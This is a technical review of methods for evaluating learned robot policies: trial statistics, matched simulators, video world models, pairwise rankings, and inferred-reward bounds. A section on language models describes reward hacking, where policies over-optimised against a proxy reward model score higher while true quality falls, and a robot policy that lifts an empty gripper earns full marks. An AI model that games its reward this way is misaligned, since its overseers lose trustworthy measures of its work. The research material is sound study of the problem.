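With STEP, the three simulated comparisons would have taken 392 trials per policy in total, instead of the 1,500 that Snyder and colleagues ran. Two earlier methods that also allow early stopping would have needed 554 and 578, so STEP saved up to 32% compared with them. Most of that saving came from the cube-stacking task, where both policies' success rates were close to zero. On the aubergine task, one of the earlier methods stopped slightly sooner than STEP.

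Comparing two policies with similar success rates takes many trials under any early-stopping rule. If the true rates for the carrot were 68% and 76%, Snyder and colleagues estimate that the engineer would have to allow for about 500 trials per policy to tell them apart with confidence, which they note is about ten times the usual number.

STEP also doesn't measure how much better the winning policy is. It tends to stop when the observed gap in success rates happens to be large, so that gap is likely to be larger than the true one. An engineer who needs an absolute success rate should run a fixed number of further trials with the winner and calculate the interval from those.

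### What the interval leaves out

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance differences between trials under the same conditions. In Cowling's study, several other things varied too.

Policies trained identically except for the random seed can perform very differently. With 100 trimmed demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy run succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while another had no successes in two sets of 10. Together they had 6 successes in 30 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 10% to 37%. But the variance across Diffusion Policy runs was about three times what independent trials would produce. Accounting for this would make the interval about 1.7 times as wide, and an estimate based on two training runs would still be unreliable. An engineer who plans to use one specific checkpoint can ignore the other runs, but someone comparing training methods would often learn more from training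 additional policies than from retesting the same ones.

Lighting could have affected Cowling's comparison of ACT with π0.5. He tested them on different days, with 223 to 394 lux at the front camera for ACT and 117 to 209 for π0.5. He checked the effect of light on one ACT policy but not on π0.5. The ACT policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials in dim light and 7 of 10 in bright light. Running more trials of each policy in its original lighting would have narrowed the intervals but not removed this problem.

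Resets are another source of error. After each trial, Cowling had 20 seconds to put three balls back in place by hand. The recordings suggest that in two of the 126 batches, the balls were one arrangement ahead of the schedule for several trials. The felt balls also wore out, and he replaced them regularly. A different operator might place the balls differently or be quicker to call a trial a failure, but the study had only one operator, so the size of this effect can't be estimated from it.

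The starting positions may matter most for actual use. Cowling chose ten arrangements at random within the area that the demonstrations covered and used the same ten for every set of trials. π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on its best arrangement and 6 of 20 on its worst, so a different ten could have given it a noticeably different success rate. Repeating the same ten arrangements measures performance on those ten more precisely, but provides no evidence about the rest of the table. A better design for the cup task would draw a new random position for each pair of trials and use it for both policies. The interval would then apply to the whole area the engineer drew from, but not to a cup outside it.

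### Simulators matched to the robot

Real trials are slow, so researchers have tried to replace some of them with simulated ones. The policy still learns from real demonstrations, and researchers use the simulator only to evaluate it. The simulator therefore only has to make the policy succeed about as often as it would on the robot, or at least rank policies in the right order.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two common robot arms. To match real movement, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed the same path as the real one. To match real appearance, they put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the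 arm.

They measured agreement with real trials in two ways. One was the Pearson correlation, which depends only on how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. A simulator that halved every success rate would therefore still have a correlation of 1. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), depends on how serious the ranking mistakes are:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

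MMRV = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Here *R* is the real success rate and *M* is the number of policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 30%. A simulator that ranks the first two in the wrong order has an MMRV of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.03. One that ranks the last two in the wrong order has an MMRV of 0.30. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse.

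With six policies on three types of task, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. Squared error on held-out demonstrations did far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. But three of the six policies came from different stages of one training run, including its very beginning, and it's easier to rank policies when their quality varies that much.

Small visual differences could change the results. Octo-Base, an openly available policy, never succeeded with the untuned simulated arm but succeeded in 29% of trials with one recoloured version. Partial fixes didn't always help. In a test with drawers, adding the photographic background and matching the drawer but not the arm increased the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Also matching the arm reduced it to 0.050.

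Other researchers have found SIMPLER less dependable with other policies and tasks. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that one policy did very badly at putting a simulated aubergine in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies. The trials covered nine tasks and tested changes in appearance, layout, instructions and objects:

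| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 | Reworded instructions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.09 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 | Changes in appearance, with a Spearman correlation of 0 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 | Changes in appearance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60 |

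REALM did best. It was also the only simulator that matched the real robot's order of difficulty, with unfamiliar objects causing the most trouble, followed by layout. But two random rankings of five policies would have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or higher about one time in nine. The real success rates also came from only five trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

A little extra training on REALM data raised the simulator's average Spearman correlation to 0.875. But the simulator then tests an altered copy of each policy, and according to the study, too much of this training can hide how a policy performs under new conditions.

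Correlations over four methods are unstable, so *H2RBench* (2026) pools four methods on four tasks into 16 pairs of simulated and real success rates. But if some tasks are easy and others hard in both simulation and reality, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator can't rank the methods within any one task. The benchmark therefore also reports MMRV for each task.

Cowling plans to build a simulated copy of his setup and run the 86 trained policies from his main comparison in it. He knows how each one did on the real arm and at what stage it failed, so this should be a more demanding test than one with five or six policies.

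Evaluators can also save labour without a simulator. *AutoEval* runs trials on a real robot almost unattended, which cut evaluators' time by more than 99% and rarely changed the ranking of policies. Using a real robot avoids any difference between simulation and reality, but each trial still takes as long as before.

### Video models in place of the robot

Building a matched simulator takes work for every new object, and coffee is hard to simulate at all. A learned video model, often called a world model, needs no hand-built scene. It is a network trained on robot recordings to predict what the cameras will see after a given action. The test starts from a real photograph. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the next images, and the policy uses those to choose its next action. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges from the generated video whether the robot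 succeeded.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that testing policies in a world model preserved their ranking, although the model had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects. Later studies report higher agreement. *RoboScape* (2025) compared checkpoints from the training of one policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated trials from RoboArena, a network of laboratories that tests policies on real robots, using 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used six policies from RoboArena's leaderboard, and *DreamTrue* (2026) tested four policies on two-armed tasks.

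| Study | Policies | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | Checkpoints of one policy | A physics simulator, 100 trials each | Pearson 0.95 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | Pearson 0.99, Spearman 0.97 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 real trials each | Pearson 0.98, MMRV 0.002 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4, on three tasks at two levels of difficulty | A physics simulator | Spearman 0.94 |

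These figures are impressive, but only two of the four studies compared the video model with real robots. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance. If those actions came from the real trials, as seems likely, the experiment shows that the model can predict the outcome of a known series of movements. A policy tested without the robot would have to respond to the generated images, as the policies in *RoboWorld* did, so mistakes in the video could affect its later actions.

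Video models tend to overestimate success rates. *DreamTrue* describes models that show the robot completing the task after it has missed the object. The line fitted to the original model's results gives a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Further training reduced the average error in the success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly higher scores in its generated trials than on the real robot, although the two correlated strongly on all four tasks. It took its 20 starting positions per task from the same distribution as the model's training data, where the model should be most accurate.

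The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. This matters especially when an engineer uses the model to choose among hundreds of checkpoints, because the search could favour whichever one benefits most from such a flaw. A few real trials of the chosen policy would help catch this.

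The usual agreement figures also don't cover rare accidents. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) suggests that a video model used for evaluation should preserve the policies' risk profile as well as their ranking and success rates. A model could predict average success well and still never show the arm hitting a person, especially if its training recordings contained no such accidents.

### Pairwise comparison across laboratories

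Laboratories can also get more trials by sharing the work. They differ in their lighting, tables and objects, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares policies only within a laboratory. An evaluator at one of seven universities arranges a scene, makes up a task and receives two policies without knowing which they are. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and records which was better and why.

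The simplest way to turn these preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a score θ and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. Two policies with equal scores each win half the time, while a policy that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Policies that were never compared directly can still be ranked through shared opponents.

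The basic model treats all comparisons as if they took place under identical conditions, although a very easy or very hard task does little to separate two policies, and some policies are good at only one kind of task. Atreya and colleagues therefore divide the tasks into groups:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ))

νₜ is the probability that a task belongs to group *t*, τₜ is the difficulty of that group, and ψ is how much better or worse a policy does on that group than its overall score predicts. Each term is roughly the probability that A does well on a task from that group and B doesn't. The computer estimates all these numbers from the preferences alone, but the researchers have to choose the number of groups.

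To test the method, Atreya and colleagues ran all seven policies on every task from 612 comparisons, a total of 4,284 trials, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. Pairwise comparisons produced rankings closer to that ranking than conventional testing at a single site did with the same number of trials.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, factories and food courts, with paid operators. Choosing pairs whose order was still uncertain gave about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs at random took about 1,000.

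A ranking may apply only to the robots and tasks used to produce it. In a separate part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues trained five policies on 100 demonstrations of each task and ranked them on different kinds of robot. The agreement between these rankings was 0.24, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The tasks also differed between robots, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement was due to the robots. In the blind comparisons, the policies had no training on the specific task, and the resulting rankings also poorly predicted which policies would do best after such training.

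Pairwise scores can't show how often a policy succeeds. Adding 10 to every θ in the Bradley–Terry model changes none of its predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. Suppose evaluators prefer whichever policy succeeds and leave out ties. A policy with a 90% success rate would then beat one with 80% in about 69% of the remaining comparisons, and so would a policy with 4.4% against one with 2%. The top-ranked policy can even fail every time. On the humanoid robot in *RoboColosseum*, no policy completed any of the five tasks, although their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

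RoboArena's progress scores give some idea of absolute performance, but evaluators choose their own tasks. If they choose harder tasks as policies improve, the average score could stay the same. Evaluators also decide for themselves what makes one trial better than another, so a fast policy that spills could win in one laboratory and lose in another. An engineer could reasonably use the resulting ranking to choose a policy to adapt to the cup task, but would still have to run trials with the cup to find out how often the policy succeeds.

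## Scoring with a hidden, inferred or uncertain reward

Success rates and pairwise preferences let an engineer judge a policy without a reward function, but they don't give its expected return, which can't be calculated without a reward. Researchers who compare learning methods can use a task whose reward they know and hide that reward from the learner. The cup task has no known reward, so the engineer has to infer one from data or work with several candidate rewards and a probability for each.

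### Hiding a known reward from the learner

In a withheld-reward benchmark, the experimenter chooses a task with a written reward function, usually in simulation, and gives the learning method only demonstrations. After training, the experimenter runs the policy and calculates its return with the hidden reward. Hussenot and colleagues tested state divergence this way, and the practice is widespread. Gavenski and colleagues counted 109 uses of 41 quantitative measures in the papers they surveyed, and reward-based measures were the most common.

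A return of 340 means little by itself, so researchers often place it on a scale between two other policies:

normalised return = (J(π) − J(random)) / (J(demonstrator) − J(random))

J(random) is the return of a policy that chooses its actions at random. A policy that does no better gets 0, and one that matches the demonstrator gets 1. The expected value difference (EVD) instead measures how much return the policy loses compared with the best possible policy:

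EVD(π, r) = J(best policy for r) − J(π), with both returns calculated from r

Suppose a random policy lifts the cup with a spill in 10% of trials and otherwise fails to lift it. The demonstrator, who always lifts the cup cleanly, is the best possible policy under both Reward 1 and Reward 2 and has a return of 1. The scores are then:

| | Normalised return, Reward 1 | EVD, Reward 1 | Normalised return, Reward 2 | EVD, Reward 2 |
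|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Policy A | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Policy B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

For example, Policy A's normalised return under Reward 1 is (0.92 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 0.91. Multiplying Reward 1 by 100 would raise A's EVD to 8 but leave its normalised return at 0.91. Potential-based shaping shifts every return by the same amount, so it changes neither measure.

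Normalised return depends heavily on the two reference policies. Suppose a task counts as solved at a return of 100 and a random policy gets 0. Gavenski and colleagues point out that a policy with a return of 75 scores 1 if the demonstrator also got 75, but 0.75 if the demonstrator got 100. A very low return for the random policy can also hide differences between the learned policy and the demonstrator. If the penalty for dropping a bottle is 2,000, as in a reward described earlier, a random policy might have a return of −2,000 and the demonstrator −5. A policy with a return of −25 would get a normalised return of 0.99, although its penalties are five times the demonstrator's.

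### What a benchmark score is evidence of

A high score may only show that the test resembled the training data. A simulator uses a number called a seed to generate the starting conditions of a trial. If the experimenter tests the policy with the seeds used for the demonstrations, the policy can score well by repeating the recorded movements. In a survey, Gavenski and colleagues found that some researchers reuse seeds, and that researchers rarely explain how they chose their seeds. They also found that six of 66 simulated environments accounted for more than 80% of all uses. Five of the six were the kind of simple task whose starting conditions barely vary.

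The score may also reflect a quirk of the implementation. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a set of very small tasks, each designed to test one possible weakness of a learning method. Two tasks are identical except that every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the best policy prolongs the trial in the first and ends it at once in the second. They tested three implementations of the same adversarial imitation method, in which a network supplies the reward during training. Two matched the expert when long trials were rewarded but did worse than a random policy when long trials were penalized. The third had the opposite problem.

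The cause was a common bug in such software. Many implementations assign a value of zero to the end of a trial. If the network's rewards are always positive, the policy learns to prolong the trial, and if they are always negative, it learns to finish quickly, whatever the demonstrator did. An implementation that prolongs trials would therefore get an undeserved advantage on any benchmark that rewards a simulated robot for staying upright.

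Freire and colleagues could find this problem because they knew the true reward. They also found that behaviour cloning often came close to the optimal return but did little better than random at sorting a list of numbers or following a curve. Such results help engineers choose a method and avoid faulty code.

Published benchmark scores don't measure how well any policy performs on the cup task. A method with an average normalised return of 0.95 on ten benchmarks has worked well on ten tasks for which somebody could write a reward. Those tasks are likely to have simple goals, such as moving forward quickly, so the method may never have had to deal with spills, grip pressure or people nearby. Published scores can also be too high because researchers often use the hidden reward to choose the method's settings, as Hussenot and colleagues showed.

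### Similar rewards, different behaviour

When a method infers a reward, the experimenter can compare it directly with the hidden one instead of testing a policy. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined whether this gives the same answer. They considered rewards that are weighted sums of features, for which researchers often measure alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights *w*′ and the user's true weights *w*:

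alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

An alignment of 1 means the learned and true weights are in the same proportions. To measure behaviour instead, the experimenter finds the best trajectory under the learned weights and calculates its reward under the true ones.

In one example, a robot has to drive to a destination, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. Two estimates of the user's weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions:

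| Weights for length and smoothness | Alignment | True reward, first destination | True reward, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the user's) | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have the same alignment, but the first produces better behaviour on the way to one destination and the second on the way to the other. A small change in the weights can make the robot take a very different path or have no effect.

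Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that there is no limit on how much reward the robot might lose, even when the alignment is arbitrarily close to 1. They also prove that good behaviour in one situation guarantees nothing about behaviour in another. In simulations of three robot tasks, the average Pearson correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward that the robot obtained was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between rewards in one situation and rewards in another was 0.44 and 0.48 for two driving tasks, and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. These simulations used random weights as estimates, and a learning method's estimates would probably be closer to the truth. Still, the results suggest that an experimenter should measure behaviour, and in several situations that the learner has not seen.

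### Judging a policy with a learned reward

For the cup task, the engineer could infer a reward from demonstrations, or from a person's comparisons of trials, and use it to score the policy. But if the policy was trained to maximise that same reward, the evaluation is circular. A high score shows that training succeeded in maximising the inferred reward, but not that this reward is right.

Suppose the inferred reward depends on the gripper's height, because the gripper and the cup rose together in every demonstration. A policy trained on this reward could learn to raise an empty gripper and would still get a perfect score. A behaviour-cloned policy, which never used the reward, would be more likely to raise the gripper with the cup in it, so the flaw would affect its score less. A learned reward can therefore be useless for evaluating a policy trained on it but reasonable for evaluating one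 trained without it.

Much of the research on this problem is about language models, where the policy is the model that generates responses and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses in which a person or a program has marked the better one. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the better response tends to get the higher score.

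Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far for a high score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. An engineer who could see only the proxy score would have concluded that the policy was still improving.

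They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score fits these formulas well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

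reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The original policy scores 0, and α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. If the peak is at d = 2, reaching it means picking the best of about 150 responses, and returning to 0 means picking the best of about 24 million. Picking from a limited number of candidates is therefore fairly safe in this example, but reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy further from the original for as long as training continues.

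Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the gold score that a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold scores came from a model in the same family as the proxies, not from people, so the constants may be quite different with human judges.

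Ordinary noise can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose each proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, and the errors average zero. Then:

expected true score = average + (proxy score − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score only 1 point above average. Responses chosen for their high proxy scores therefore tend to be worse than those scores indicate, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. The true score will fall as the proxy score rises only if the errors are of a different kind, such as flaws like the empty gripper that matter more as optimisation finds more extreme responses.

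Later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, it found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation is consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the one before. The effect of the amount of data is harder to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

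### Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons where it gives the better response the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores responses from the current policy, which may differ substantially from the responses in the test. Held-out loss for a policy has a similar weakness.

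In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reward model's accuracy matters in practice. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

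They then used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, and the relation was much weaker. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some reward models with top scores didn't improve the policy at all. This tended to happen when the reward model and the policy had different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

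Other studies compare two tests of the same reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, with a new one, CARE. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning, and compares their accuracy with a score that also depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

| Test of the reward model | Use of the reward model | Correlation with the quality of the result |
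|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
| M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning, 17 reward models | Below 0.32 |
| CARE | The same 17 reward models | Above 0.77 |
| Plain accuracy in *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and reasoning in *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |

The low figure for plain accuracy in *R-Align* is partly due to the choice of reward models. Their accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and it is hard for any measure to predict much over such a narrow range. The high figures also need some caution because in each case the researchers were testing a measure they had designed. The same applies to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which reports that its own test predicts policy quality significantly better than other benchmarks.

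These results come from text, and robots may differ, but they suggest that an engineer can trust a learned reward more for choosing among finished policies than for evaluating a policy trained on it. Even then, when the engineer picks the best of 700 checkpoints, flaws in the reward could affect which one scores highest. If the reward was used in training, the engineer could learn a second one from separate comparisons, including some of the new policy's own trials, and evaluate the policy with that. This only partly removes the circularity, because both rewards could depend on the gripper's height for the same reason. A person watching a few of the highest-scoring trials would immediately see that the gripper is empty.

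### Keeping several candidate rewards

A single inferred reward hides the fact that many others fit the demonstrations. The engineer can instead keep several candidates and give each a probability. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that Reward 1 is right, because a spill hardly matters, and a 10% chance that Reward 2 is right. The average returns of the two policies are:

Policy A: 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.848

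Policy B: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.80

Policy A is better on average, but its loss against the demonstrator has a 10% chance of being 0.80 instead of 0.08, while B's loss is 0.20 either way. Value at risk, a measure from finance, can account for this. The 95% value at risk is the smallest number that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. For A it is 0.80, because the loss has only a 90% chance of being 0.08. For B it is 0.20, so a cautious engineer would choose B.

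The choice of 95% matters because the 90% value at risk is only 0.08 for A, which makes A the safer policy by that measure. Conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst part of the distribution, is less sensitive to the chosen level. A's average loss is 0.80 over the worst 10% of the distribution and still 0.44 over the worst 20%.

Averaging also requires the candidate rewards to share a scale. Multiplying Reward 2 by 10 would not change how it ranks policies, but A's average return would become 0.828 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.03 and B's would become 0.72 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.52, so B would now win on average too. The demonstrations don't determine which scale is right, so the engineer has to decide how bad a spill under Reward 2 is compared with a failed lift under Reward 1.

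### A bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. The method works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a prior, which says how probable each set of weights is before anybody looks at the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum treat all sets of weights as equally probable.
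2. The engineer assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions, according to the Boltzmann model described earlier. Its reliability parameter, called β there, is *c* in their paper.
3. A computer draws a large number of reward functions at random, so that those that make the demonstrations more probable come up more often. This technique is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.
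4. For each reward function drawn, the computer finds the best possible policy and calculates the EVD of the policy being evaluated.
5. The computer sorts these losses from smallest to largest and picks one near the top as the bound.

The loss to pick in step 5 is number *k* in the sorted list:

k = Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

Here *N* is the number of reward functions drawn, α is the level of the value at risk, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, *k* is 961. The simple estimate of the 95% value at risk would be the 950th loss, and the extra 11 places allow for sampling error. The formula treats the draws as independent, but in practice successive draws resemble each other, so more are needed than the formula implies.

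This loss compares the learned policy with the best possible policy, which may not be the demonstrator's. In the cup example the two are equally good. If the demonstrator sometimes spilled coffee by mistake, a policy that never spilled would get credit for the improvement, which it would not get under held-out loss or state divergence.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random navigation tasks, where an agent crossed a grid of different terrains without knowing the penalty for each. For one type of learned policy, the 95% bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire gave 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine, even though returns in these tasks could differ by at most 10. That guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's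 value after one.

They also ranked three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving, in which the car often changed lanes. For comparison, they used the largest difference between the policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's, a stricter version of the bound from Abbeel and Ng:

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature difference | Bound on the 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
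| Avoids other cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random, without regard to other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature difference ranks the safe policy worst, because that policy spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The value at risk ranks all three policies correctly. A reward that put a large weight on the right lane would make the demonstrator's lane changes very improbable, so such rewards are rarely sampled.

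### Priors and the demonstrator's mistakes

The confidence level of these bounds covers only the random drawing of reward functions. If the prior or the model of the demonstrator is wrong, a 95% bound can fail much more often than one time in 20.

In the cup example, A has the higher average return as long as the probability of Reward 2 is below one in six. A's 95% value at risk rises from 0.08 to 0.80 when that probability passes 5%. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the demonstrations can't change the probability the engineer first set, so the choice between A and B depends entirely on that prior. A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem, since the engineer still has to choose the features that the weights apply to.

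If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the assumed reliability determines how much the demonstrations reveal. Suppose again that each demonstration is one choice among a clean lift, a spill and a failed lift, and that the engineer starts with a 10% probability for Reward 2:

| Demonstrations | Assumed reliability β | Probability of Reward 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean lifts | 50 | 10% |
| 10 clean lifts | 5 | 71% |
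| 10 clean lifts and 1 spill | 5 | 0.04% |

With β = 50, the demonstrator would almost never spill under either reward, so ten clean lifts don't help distinguish the two. With β = 5, a demonstrator who didn't mind spills would probably have spilled at least once, so ten clean lifts are good evidence for Reward 2. Policy B then becomes the better choice even on average. A single spill reverses this almost completely, even if lagging controls caused it.

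Brown and Niekum found a similar sensitivity in their navigation tasks. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, assuming *c* = 50 often produced bounds below the true loss, because the method treated the random actions as deliberate. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than the one based on feature differences. They knew how noisy the demonstrator was because they had programmed it. An engineer working with a person would have to estimate the noise, or calculate the bound for several values of *c* and use the largest bound.

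The method also takes a lot of computing because it has to find the best policy for every reward function it draws. This is quick on a grid of 81 squares but very slow for an arm with six joints and two cameras. The method also needs a simulator or some other model of how the arm and the cup respond, and a list of features that includes everything important.

The engineer can at least take a large bound as a sign that more information is needed. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes asking the demonstrator the questions that should reduce the value at risk most. For Policies A and B, a good request would be a demonstration with the overfull cup described earlier.
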